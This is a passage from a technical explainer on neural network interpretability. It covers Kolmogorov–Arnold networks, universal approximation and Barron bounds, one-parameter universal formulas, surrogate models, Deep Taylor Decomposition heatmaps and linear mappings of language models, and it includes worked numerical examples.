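where λ, μᵣ and μᵢ are three of the inputs. They then proved a limit on how far twice the signature can be from the slope.

Liu and colleagues repeated the prediction task with a [17, 1, 14] KAN, which has one hidden node and an output for each of 14 signature values. It reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters, while DeepMind's network reached 78.0% with about 300,000. The plot showed that μᵣ mattered most and μᵢ and λ mattered a little. A KAN with only these three inputs still reached 78.2%.

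The small size is due more to the task than to KANs. According to a note added to the paper, another group later reached 80% accuracy with an ordinary network of just 60 parameters. The KAN and DeepMind studies also differed on which input was most important. DeepMind's analysis had identified μᵢ, but in the KAN experiments μᵣ alone gave 65.0% accuracy and μᵢ alone gave 43.8%.

The most accurate formula from a KAN reached 84.0% accuracy, slightly better than the slope's 83.1%, and its values track the slope almost perfectly (r² = 0.997). But it consists of nested exponentials, sines, tangents and arctangents with about two dozen fitted constants. The slope is the mathematicians' version and the one that led to a theorem. Liu and colleagues obtained an expression resembling it only after assuming that the answer was one polynomial divided by another.

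In a second experiment, they looked for relationships among all 18 invariants without choosing one to predict. They trained [18, 1, 1] KANs to distinguish real knots from fakes, which they made by shuffling each invariant's values among the knots. They fixed the last curve as a narrow bell centred on zero, so the other 18 curves had to add up to about zero for real knots. They trained 200 networks, using 100 random seeds at each of two penalty strengths.

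The networks fell into three groups, each showing a different relationship. The first was the dependence of the signature on μᵣ and λ. The second was that the cusp volume equals μᵣλ, which is true by definition. The third linked two geometric measures, the injectivity radius and the real part of the short geodesic, and mathematicians already knew of it. The paper states that "we have not discovered anything new yet". Recovering known facts without being told them is still good evidence that the method finds real structure. But each network showed only one relationship, so someone who trained a single KAN would have missed the other two.

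### Different curves, same function

Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, study when the data determine the curves in a KAN with one hidden layer. They prove that the common method of centring, which shifts each curve so that its average is zero, is not enough to determine them.

One remaining freedom is mostly harmless. We can double every curve going into a hidden node and stretch the outgoing curve to compensate, or flip all the incoming curves upside down and mirror the outgoing one. A more damaging freedom arises when two hidden nodes have straight-line outgoing curves. The network then uses only the sum of their incoming curves, and we can divide this sum between the nodes however we like. For example, sin x can become w(x) in one node and sin x − w(x) in the other, for any centred curve w, and neither curve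 need look like a sine. We can split a weight matrix into a random matrix and a remainder in the same way.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai also prove a uniqueness result for a single hidden node. It assumes that all the curves are continuous, at least two incoming curves are not constant, and the outgoing curve always rises or always falls. If we centre the curves and fix the overall size of the incoming ones, the curves are unique except for a flip of sign. The division network meets these conditions when its inputs stay within a positive range, so any other single-node KAN that computes x/y there must also use logarithms, though perhaps to a different base. The two-node multiplication networks have no such guarantee, and they leave open what conditions would make the curves unique in networks with several nodes.

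A KAN's predictions can therefore keep getting more accurate as data accumulate without its curves ever converging. This is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the curves, though not for someone who only wants predictions.

Trained curves often match no short formula. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, measure this with symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active curves that a short sum of named functions can match within a set tolerance. They trained standard KANs on four real datasets. When they allowed one named function per curve and an error of 1% of the curve's variation, the median score was 10.5% for one dataset and zero for the other three.

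A high score isn't sufficient either, because KANs and ReLU networks are closely related. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025) shows how to convert exactly between the two when a KAN's curves consist of straight segments. Converting a ReLU network into a KAN turns each first-layer weight into a sloping line and each later weight into a line with one bend. In the other direction, a curve with four segments becomes four ReLU units, so a KAN layer with five nodes on each side can require 100 units.

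Converting a trained ReLU network to a KAN only redraws the same weights as curves, although Schoots and colleagues suggest that users could do this to gain a KAN's interpretability. The three majority networks from earlier would become three KANs with simple curves, and we would know no more about them than before. A ReLU network with random weights would convert just as well, and it would have a symbolic fidelity of 100% if ReLU were on the list of named functions.

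### Putting the names in during training

Several methods try to improve the step that replaces curves with named functions. The standard procedure fits each curve separately, which makes the choice of function sensitive to the starting values and ignores effects on the rest of the network. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) chooses replacements in the context of the whole network, which cut the median test error by up to 99.8%. *KAN-SR* (2025) adds simplification steps from an earlier formula-finding program and reports recovering more formulas on a standard benchmark.

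Bagrow and Bongard go further and include the named functions from the start. In their version, S2KAN, each curve is a sum of terms from a menu of named functions, waves, polynomials and a spline. Every term has a switch, and a penalty based on description length encourages training to turn switches off. These are the median results on the four datasets, with the standard KAN first in each pair:

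| Predicted quantity | Test R² | Parameters | Fidelity: one function, 1% error | Fidelity: three functions, 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 0.911 / 0.912 | 450 / 104 | 10.5% / 22.4% | 59.6% / 91.3% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 / 0.894 | 6,720 / 76 | 0% / 77.8% | 83.2% / 94.4% |
| Output of a power plant | 0.932 / 0.937 | 375 / 37 | 0% / 35.5% | 74.5% / 92.9% |
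| Critical temperature of a superconductor | 0.696 / 0.682 | 450 / 61 | 0% / 19.4% | 33.9% / 65.9% |

The new networks are much smaller and about as accurate. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that the fidelity scores somewhat favour these networks, because the functions used for scoring overlap with those available during training.

A better test is whether the networks correctly predict the effect of changing one input. Concrete generally gets stronger as it ages. When only the age changed, the standard KAN predicted a noticeable loss of strength for 63.5% of recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN, although S2KAN's average error was slightly higher. The two networks were trained with different objectives, so the named functions may not be the cause of the difference.

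The names themselves can mislead. In one of the concrete networks, the most important branch combines the logarithm of age with two wave terms. Nothing about ageing concrete oscillates, and the researchers warn against interpreting the wave terms as physical oscillations. The terms happen to add up to a suitable curve over the ages in the data.

Simpler curves can also lose the behaviour they are supposed to describe. Bagrow and Bongard trained both kinds of network on a simulated food chain whose populations vary chaotically, so small differences between starting points grow over time. The true growth rate of these differences is 0.00814, and the standard KAN's median was 0.00666. With the same penalty strength as in the table, S2KAN matched all its curves with short formulas in the median run, but its median growth rate was about zero, so the chaos had disappeared. With a weaker penalty,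 S2KAN preserved the chaos about as well as the standard KAN did.

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-KAN*, are stricter and make each unit settle on exactly one named function. Given 250 samples of x², their network chose x followed by x², with a relative error of about 0.00001. They also tried

sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x)

and the error was still below 1%. The network picked sine, cosine and 1/(1 + x²), all of which appear in the target, but put them together differently. The target multiplies a sine by 1/(1 + x²), while the network nests sines inside a cosine and inside 1/(1 + s²), where s is a sum from the layer before. It found the right ingredients but the wrong recipe.

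### How far this has scaled

All these successes involve small networks. The knot KAN has 31 curves, and the largest standard KAN in the table has 448. Liu and colleagues found that their KANs typically trained ten times slower than ordinary networks and were about equally accurate on a collection of physics formulas.

*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), which tests KAN layers in language models, notes that the original evidence for KANs is strongest for fitting scientific data and finding formulas. It adds that a KAN variant has successfully replaced standard layers in image models, though this result concerns performance, not whether anyone can read the curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

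Even if training at that scale worked, the result would be hard to read. A KAN layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million curves. Faroughi and colleagues point out that a deep KAN, written as one formula, can be as opaque as an ordinary network even when every curve in it is simple.

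## What does universal approximation leave undetermined?

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that an ordinary neural network with enough units in a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a chosen region as closely as we like. Every unit uses the same simple curve, which avoids the fractal functions of the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula, but the match is only approximate. The theorem doesn't determine how many units the network needs, how to find its weights, or what it does on inputs outside that region. It also doesn't show how any other system computes the same function.

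### The theorem

A network with one hidden layer of n units computes

c₁σ(w₁·x − θ₁) + … + cₙσ(wₙ·x − θₙ)

Here x is the list of inputs, each w·x is a weighted sum of them, and σ is the activation function. Each θ shifts a unit's curve left or right, and each c sets how much the unit adds to the output. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any positive error, the theorem guarantees that there is some n and some choice of weights for which the network stays within that error of f at every point of the region.

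The region must be closed. On the interval 0 < x ≤ 1, the function 1/x is continuous but grows without limit near 0, so no network with a continuous activation function can approximate it to within a fixed error there.

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989), Cybenko proved the theorem for every continuous sigmoid, a curve that goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a similar result independently. The most general version, according to Ismailov, is by Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken, who showed in 1993 that a continuous activation function works if and only if it is not a polynomial. For example, if every unit squares its input, the output is a quadratic however many units there are, and every quadratic differs from x³ by at least 0.25 somewhere between −1 and 1.

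### Building x² out of steps

With one input, we can build the network by hand. A sigmoid unit with a very large weight is nearly a step function, off on one side of a threshold and on at the other. To approximate x² between 0 and 1, we place steps at 1/200, 2/200 and so on up to 1, and make the height of each step equal to the increase in x² since the previous one. The output is then the value of x² at the last step passed. The slope of x² is at most 2 in this range, so the error is at most 2 × 1/200 = 0.01.

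We can also think of this network as a row of bumps. Switching one step on and the next one off gives a bump that covers a single interval, and we set the bump's height to the value of f there. The network is then a table with 200 entries, much like the row-lookup network for majority. The same method works for any continuous function of one input, because such a function hardly changes over a short enough interval.

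ReLU units can approximate x² to within 0.01 with far fewer parts:

0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.4·[ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.8)]

This network joins points on the curve with five straight line segments. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.26, and the true value is 0.25. Neither network multiplies x by itself.

### What the guarantee omits

Cybenko's proof for several inputs works by contradiction and doesn't build a network. It assumes that networks can't approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well. Given such a function, a standard theorem provides a way of weighting the points of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, so that every unit's weighted output sums to zero over the cube. Making the units steeper turns them into switches that are on for one side of a flat boundary and off for the other. The weights on each side of every such boundary must therefore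 sum to zero, which is possible only if there is no weight anywhere, contradicting the theorem.

The proof does not specify how large the network must be or what weights it needs. Cybenko acknowledged that he had "focused only on existence", and strongly suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

The required size also depends on the number of layers. Two ReLU units can compute the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function ten times in a row takes 20 units in ten layers and gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. With one hidden layer, n ReLU units can make at most n + 1 pieces, so the same zigzag needs at least 1,023 units. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) credits Montúfar with first showing that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

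The existence of good weights also does not mean that training will find them, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Some theorems come with a training procedure, but *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as preliminary and typically limited to shallow networks and simple target functions.

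Universal approximation doesn't constrain what a network outputs outside the region. The two networks for x² both stay within 0.01 of it between 0 and 1, but at x = 3, where the true value is 9, the staircase outputs 1 and the ReLU network outputs 4.6. Even inside the region, if the target is a set of categories with sharp borders, a continuous network must get some points near the borders wrong. Cybenko proved that the total volume of these errors can be as small as we like, but noted that this version of the theorem doesn't guarantee where they are.

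*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls approximation theorems "necessary but not sufficient explanations of deep learning". They explain even less about a particular trained network, because they would hold whatever that network had learned.

### A condition that gives a rate

We can say more about size if we assume more about f. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, used a measure of how strongly a function oscillates. Write f as a sum of waves, possibly infinitely many, multiply the size of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. If the total, C_f, is finite, then for every n there is a network with n sigmoid units for which

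average squared error ≤ (2rC_f)² / n

where the average is over a ball of radius r. For example, cos(5x₁) has C_f = 5, so on a ball of radius 1 the bound is 100/n, and 10,000 units are enough for an average squared error of 0.01. This holds whether the function has three inputs or three thousand.

The proof uses random sampling, much like an opinion poll. A function with finite C_f is an average over an infinite population of units. The average of n units, drawn at random in the right proportions, approximates the function with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

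A network can do this because it adjusts its units to suit f. Suppose instead that we must choose the n building blocks in advance and can adjust only how much of each to use. Barron proved that for some functions with the same limit on C_f, the squared error then can't shrink faster than (1/n)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving an error that shrinks at this rate takes 1,024 times as many building blocks, while the network's bound halves when n doubles.

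Barron notes that C_f can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for functions with many derivatives. He also didn't know of any method that provably finds accurate weights in a reasonable time for all these functions, although one can achieve the bound by adding the units one at a time.

A function with a large bound can still be easy for a network to compute. For yes-or-no functions, Barron bounds C_f using the total size of the coefficients in an expansion like the ±1 polynomial for majority. He cites a proof by Siu and Bruck that for majority this total grows faster than any fixed power of the number of voters. Yet one threshold unit can compute majority by adding up the votes.

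Unlike the universal approximation theorem, Barron's condition excludes some functions, so we learn something about f when we find that C_f is small. But C_f depends only on f, so it can't distinguish between networks that compute f.

### Must the network grow?

Whether a closer match needs more units depends on the number of inputs and layers, though Ismailov found hundreds of papers which state or imply that it always does. Standard proofs of the theorem add units to reduce the error, but they don't show that the extra units are necessary. With two or more inputs and one hidden layer, no fixed number of units is enough for every continuous function, whatever the activation function. A fixed number is enough if the network has two hidden layers and a specially built activation function. For d inputs, the 3d + 2 units described earlier are enough, and Ismailov conjectures that the minimum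 is 3d + 1.

With one input, a single hidden unit is enough. The polynomials with fractions as coefficients can be put in a numbered list, and for any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, some polynomial in the list is as close to it as we like. Ismailov builds an activation function that copies the first polynomial between 1 and 2, the second between 3 and 4, the third between 5 and 6, and so on, and joins the copies smoothly. If the 5,000th polynomial is close to f, the unit adds 9,999 to its input and outputs the value of the activation function there. The activation function already contains approximations to every continuous function on the interval, and the unit's one adjustable number selects which one to use.

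### One number that fits any data

We can do something similar with school mathematics. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, showed that the formula

sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

can fit any list of values between 0 and 1. Here x is the position in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is the number of bits of accuracy per value, and α is the only parameter adjusted to the data. With different values of α, the formula draws outlines of animals, produces a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", or generates small colour pictures.

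Boué first explains a simpler version without the sine. Take the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, and write each in binary with two bits: 11, 01 and 10. Join them to get 0.110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal. To recover the values, start with this number and move two bits to the left each time, by doubling it twice and dropping the whole part after each doubling:

| Position | Binary | Decimal | Original value | Error |
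| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.110110 | 0.84375 | 0.75 | 0.09375 |
| 1 | 0.0110 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each result starts with the right two bits, so it is within 1/4 of the original value. With τ bits per value, the error is always less than 1/2^τ.

The sine version uses the same mechanism, but the formula makes it harder to see. It doubles the angle inside a sine instead of doubling the number, and whole turns drop out because the sine repeats after each one. Boué converts each value to a fraction of a turn, joins the bits of these fractions as before, and converts the resulting number to α. The conversion increases the largest possible error by a factor of 2π (about six), but the formula is now smooth.

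Like Song and colleagues' staircase, the curve is smooth only in the technical sense. With τ = 8 and α near 0.5, it rises and falls about 16,000 times between the second and third values in the list, and even faster after that.

The formula doesn't compress the data. Boué calculates that encoding 1,000 points at 8 bits each takes a parameter of about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. He also encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in a parameter of about 230 digits. The formula reproduced all 95, but from the 96th day on its predictions were random values within the range of the earlier prices, because the parameter had no meaningful digits left.

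### Universal formulas

Boué's formula fits a list of separate points. Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proved that a fixed-size network whose activation functions are sines and arcsines can approximate a whole continuous function to any accuracy. Only the weights change from one function to another.

His simplest construction uses the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, and almost any smooth curve that isn't a polynomial. It cuts the input region into N small cells and numbers them. The smooth curve turns each cell's number into a new value, and the network multiplies this value by a weight s and keeps only the part after the decimal point. With a suitable curve and scale, no cell's value is a sum of rational multiples of the others. Then, as s increases, the list of N results comes arbitrarily close to every list of N numbers between 0 and 1.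 So a single value of s can encode approximately the right output for every cell.

In *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) store the table in remainders instead, which lets them calculate how large the weight has to be. The three values from before, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, are 3, 1 and 2 quarters. If we assign the divisors 5, 7 and 9 to the three cells, the number 218 stores all three values, because dividing it by these divisors leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 2. Fan and colleagues use much larger divisors, no two of which share a factor, so the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that a suitable number exists for any table.

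For functions of one variable with values between −1 and 1 and slopes of at most 1, the network has five layers, none wider than four units. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives an upper limit of about 252,000 bits for the stored number. An ordinary table of the same 200 values, at 9 bits each, takes 1,800 bits.

Most familiar activation functions can't do any of this. Yarotsky shows that a fixed-size network of units such as ReLUs or ordinary sigmoids can produce only a limited number of wiggles, so it can't closely approximate a function with more. The sine and floor functions avoid this limit because sine oscillates forever and floor has infinitely many steps.

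A computer also has to store the parameters. In *Structure of universal formulas* (2023), Yarotsky gives a simple limit. If a formula has p parameters of B bits each, and it must be able to match any N values up to size M to within an error ε, then

N · log₂(M/ε) ≤ pB

A 64-bit number can store at most eight arbitrary values with 8 bits of accuracy each, so a thousand such values need at least 125 of these numbers, whatever formula is used.

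### Memorising and generalising

Yarotsky also distinguishes formulas that can approximate any continuous function on a whole interval from those that can fit any finite set of points but can't approximate every continuous function. He calls the second kind "especially dangerous". They can match any training data perfectly, but can hardly ever match the true function between the data points. One example is a sine network with two hidden layers and a single unit in the second.

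Some short formulas can't even fit every small set of points. Yarotsky's example is c·sin(ωx), which has two parameters but can't take the signs +, +, +, −, + at five evenly spaced points, whatever c and ω are. On any sine wave, the values at equal distances on either side of a point add up to the value at that point times a constant, which for a given wave depends only on the spacing. These signs would require the same constant to be positive at the second point and negative at the fourth, which is impossible.

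If c·sin(ωx) matches a long series of evenly spaced measurements, that is evidence that the data behave like a wave, because it can't match most such series. Boué's formula would have matched any series, so its fit isn't evidence of anything. But whether the sine's fit is evidence depends on where the measurements are taken. If no measurement point is a linear combination of the others with rational coefficients, c·sin(ωx) can fit any values.

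### Counting bits instead of parameters

Counting parameters is therefore a poor measure of simplicity. Suppose that 1,000 measurements, rounded to 8 bits, lie on a straight line. The line has two parameters, which take only 64 bits even at 32 bits each. Boué's formula has one parameter, but that parameter takes about 8,000 bits.

Boué suggests measuring description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to write down the formula and its parameters, plus those needed to record the remaining errors. If the measurements scatter around the line, recording the scatter adds to the total, but the line still gives a shorter description than the raw data as long as the scatter takes noticeably fewer than 8 bits per point. A formula that merely stores the data doesn't shorten the description.

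Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* shows that one can also use description length to choose the number of units in a network from the data, without knowing C_f in advance. The resulting error bounds are similar to those for a well-chosen fixed number of units.

However, a short description of a function doesn't have to describe how a network computes it. "Square the input" is far shorter than a description of either of the two networks for x², but it doesn't describe how either one works.

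### Surrogates

Researchers sometimes explain a complicated model with a surrogate, a simpler model trained to give the same outputs. Universal approximation guarantees that for any continuous function, some network with one hidden layer will match it on a given region. So the existence of a matching surrogate is not evidence that the original works in the same way. This is still true if the surrogate matches the original's slopes as well as its outputs, because *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) proves that a fixed-size network can approximate both for any sufficiently smooth function.

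A surrogate can still help predict the original's outputs on inputs like those used to compare the two. If it is also much shorter than a table of those outputs, it has captured some regularity in the function. Neither fact concerns the original's internal parts.

Suppose someone uses the five-unit ReLU network as a surrogate for the 200-step staircase. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.02 for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing the surrogate's unit that switches on at 0.6 lowers its output at x = 1 by 0.16, while removing the staircase's step at 0.6 lowers its output there by about 0.006.

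## What does a Taylor expansion explain about a single output?

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes at that point. Nearly every network has one at nearly every input, because it requires only that the slopes exist. Researchers use these expansions to explain a single output, such as a network's detection of a building in one photograph, by giving each part of the input a share of the credit. The shares depend on which point the researchers choose, and the expansion may be accurate only very close to that point.

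### From slopes to shares

Take a function f of several inputs and a reference point r. The first-order expansion is

f(x) = f(r) + s₁(x₁ − r₁) + … + sₙ(xₙ − rₙ) + remainder

Each s is the slope of f at r for one input, meaning how fast the output changes when only that input changes. The remainder is whatever these straight-line terms leave out. For a smooth function, halving the distance between x and r typically divides the remainder by about four.

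If f is zero at the reference point, we can treat each term sᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) as one input's share of the output. The shares then add up to the output, apart from the remainder. These are the shares for f(x, y) = xy at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6:

| Reference point | Slopes there | Share of x | Share of y | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 0 and 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 3 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
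| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The expansions from (2, 0) and (0, 3) are both exact, but the first attributes the whole output to y and the second attributes it all to x. They differ because each uses a different comparison. The output would fall by 6 if y were 0 instead of 3, or if x were 0 instead of 2. Both statements are correct, and they conflict only if we leave out the comparison and say that one input "produced" the 6. In the expansion from (0, 0), both inputs change at once, and the whole output ends up in a remainder that can't be assigned to either input alone. Methods that mask inputs in many combinations average over such comparisons, but they still require a choice of what replaces a masked input.

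### Where the expansion is exact

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its first-order Taylor expansion can be exact. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) defines the linear region around an input as all the points reachable from it without a change in the network's slopes. If the reference point is in this region, the remainder is zero. If it is outside, the slopes there may be completely different, so the error has no general bound.

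The counting network for majority has three such regions if we let votes take values between 0 and 1. Its output is 0 when the total t is below 1, t − 1 when t is between 1 and 2, and 1 when t is above 2. When all three votes are yes, t is 3 and all the slopes are zero, so any reference point in the same region gives every vote a share of zero. These shares correctly show that a small change to one vote doesn't affect the output, but they don't explain why the output is 1.

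Choosing a reference point further away doesn't help. At a reference point where all three votes are 0.5, the output is 0.5 and each slope is 1, so the expansion gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 for the unanimous vote, twice the true value.

In deep networks the regions can be tiny. The ten-layer zigzag from the previous section has 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1, so a valid reference point has to be within about a thousandth of the input.

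### Dividing the output among pixels

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) wanted to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, they assign each pixel a relevance score and display the scores as a heatmap. They call a heatmap consistent if no score is negative and the scores add up to the network's output.

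They also show that dividing the output equally among all the pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, produces a consistent heatmap for any network and any image. They conclude that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and that the rest has to come from the choice of algorithm.

Their algorithm starts from a Taylor expansion around a reference point. They think a good reference point removes the object the network detected and changes as little else as possible, like a photograph with only the building blurred. Formally, they suggest the nearest point where the output is zero. For the function xy at (2.99, 3), that point is (0, 3), so x gets all the credit. At (3.01, 3), it is (3.01, 0), so y gets all the credit, even though the output has only changed from 8.97 to 9.03.

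Finding the nearest input where a whole network outputs zero is slow and may fail. Deep networks also have noisy gradients, and a tiny, meaningless change to an image can change the output a lot. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore applies the Taylor expansion to one unit at a time.

Consider a ReLU unit with weights 1, 2 and −1 and inputs 3, 1 and 1. Its output is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. To find a reference point, we move from the input in some direction until the output reaches zero. Sixt and Landgraf describe several rules for doing this, and three of them give the following shares:

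| Rule | Reference point | Shares of the three inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the nearest zero | (2.33, −0.33, 1.67) | 0.67, 2.67, 0.67 |
| Shrink only the inputs with positive weights | (0.6, 0.2, 1) | 2.4, 1.6, 0 |
| Set every input to zero | (0, 0, 0) | 3, 2, −1 |

Each row adds up to 4, and each expansion is exact. But the rules differ on which input matters most, and the last input's share is positive, zero or negative depending on the rule. The nearest-zero rule gives it a positive share despite its negative weight, because moving to that rule's reference point raises the input, which lowers the output.

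For a whole network, the method starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below. Each unit's relevance is a function of the next layer down, so the method expands it around a new reference point and divides it again, continuing down to the pixels. A shortcut avoids computing the reference points by assuming that each unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, then applying one of the single-unit rules at every layer.

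### What the reference points can justify

Deep Taylor Decomposition became the theoretical basis for layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular family of heatmap methods, and users cited the theory as a reason to trust these methods. In their analysis of the theory for ReLU networks, Sixt and Landgraf first proved that working layer by layer never enlarges the region in which a reference point is valid, so the method is still limited to the tiny regions of a deep network.

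They then considered reference points that stay fixed while the input moves within its region. In this case the layer-by-layer calculations cancel out, and each share is essentially the slope of the whole network multiplied by the input's distance from the reference point. With a reference point of zero, this is an older, simpler method called gradient times input. Yet one aim of Deep Taylor was to find something more stable than that slope.

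If the reference point moves with the input, the result can be almost anything. Suppose a hidden unit has activation a = 4, reference value r = 1 and relevance c(a − r). The layer below receives shares that depend on the slope of this relevance:

- If r stays at 1 when a changes slightly, the slope is c.
- If r rises as fast as a, the slope is zero and the layer below gets no credit.
- If r rises three times as fast as a, the slope is −2c, so the shares double and change sign.

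The reference value at this input is 1 in all three cases. Only its behaviour at nearby inputs differs, and the theory does not restrict that behaviour. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one could use the theory to justify virtually any explanation. A fixed rule still gives a definite heatmap, but the Taylor argument gives no reason to prefer that rule to a rival.

They also tested whether the usual rules choose valid reference points. They built a three-layer network with random weights that takes ten numbers as input, and ran it on 1,000 random inputs. They then checked whether the network had the same slopes at each reference point as at the input, which is necessary for the two to share a region. No rule chose points that passed every time. For one rule, only 38.7% of the reference points passed, and 13.85% gave the same output as the input, so comparing those points with the input could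 not explain the output at all.

One small untrained network is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee validity, but not how often they fail in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks because they can have many more regions. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function would remove the borders between regions, but each layer would then add a higher-order derivative, and nobody knows how these derivatives behave in long chains.

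### Heatmaps that ignore the later layers

An earlier paper, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), found a more practical problem. It studied Deep Taylor and seven related methods, and found that the heatmaps from all except DeepLIFT did not depend on the parameters of the network's later layers. The paper points out that Deep Taylor fails a standard control, in which resetting a network's parameters to their starting values should change its heatmaps.

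The cause is repeated mixing. The rule that shrinks only inputs with positive weights never passes down a negative share. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6/50.4. The heatmap at the bottom is almost the same in both cases, so it hardly depends on which output we asked about.

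The method's defenders had some evidence. Arras and colleagues tested heatmaps on questions about pictures of simple objects, where the correct regions are known, and found that this rule highlighted the right objects particularly well. They suggested that the problem might matter mainly in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf used the same set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Asking a different question changed the heatmap considerably, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question gave nearly the same heatmap as explaining the right one. They traced this to the network's design, which combines the question with every pair of image locations before the later layers. Relevant locations therefore become more active early on, and the heatmap shows this activity. Altering the final layers so that the network answered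 "sphere" instead of "cube" would not show in the heatmap.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing rules. They kept the positive-weight rule for the layers that scan the image and used the zero reference for the later ones, and their heatmaps did change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf reply that this change depends on distant parts of the image mixing little in the scanning layers, and that the heatmap still has a fixed pattern within each cell of a coarse grid, so only the brightness of the cells can change.

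### A linear map for one prompt

Taylor shares simplify what a network does at one input. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, instead aims to reproduce a language model's whole prediction with a linear map. The model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, then computes an output embedding from which it predicts the next token.

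The idea comes from simpler networks. Arcadia Science (2025) describes how, in a ReLU network with no added constants, multiplying the input by the matrix of the network's slopes gives exactly the right output. The same matrix works throughout a linear region. Language models have other kinds of parts, but Golden observes that in many models each part multiplies its input x by something that itself depends on x. He freezes that multiplier at the value it takes for one prompt:

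| Part | What it does | What Golden freezes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation | divides a list by a measure of its spread | the spread |
| Swish activation | multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x | that number |
| Attention | mixes information from different tokens | the proportions of the mix |

The model runs as usual, so its output doesn't change, but the software treats the frozen values as constants when it calculates derivatives. This gives one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, the models had up to 70 billion parameters, and the errors were about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ at lower precision.

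The frozen map is not a Taylor expansion, because it reproduces the output but gets the effect of small changes wrong. For example, Swish turns 2 into 2 × 0.881 = 1.762. With 0.881 frozen, the map is 0.881x, which is exact at 2. If x rises to 2.1, the true output rises by 0.109, but the frozen map's output rises by only 0.088. Multiplying the change in x by the ordinary slope, 1.091, gives the correct rise, but multiplying x itself by the slope gives 1.091 × 2 = 2.18 instead of 1.762.

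### How much does the map explain?

We can always find a matrix that reproduces a network's output exactly at a single input. For any input list x that isn't all zeros and any output list y, the matrix with entries yᵢxⱼ/|x|² turns x into y, where |x|² is the sum of the squares of the entries of x. We can write down this matrix knowing only the network's input and output. For a prompt with k tokens, we can build one such matrix for each token and divide them all by k, so that the results add up to y.

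Golden's matrices are more informative because he calculates them from the model's own weights, but they also depend on what he freezes. Llama 3 has units that multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices. Golden freezes the Swish part and keeps Zx as the linear part. We could instead freeze Zx and Swish's multiplier and keep Wx, which would give a different but equally exact map. The same problem occurs with the function xy. At (2, 3), freezing y gives the map 3x, which credits x with the whole output, while freezing x gives 2y, which credits y instead.

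Freezing also removes some of the behaviour we might want to explain. If a model predicts "Golden" because it attended to the word "Marin", the map includes the effect of that attention but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

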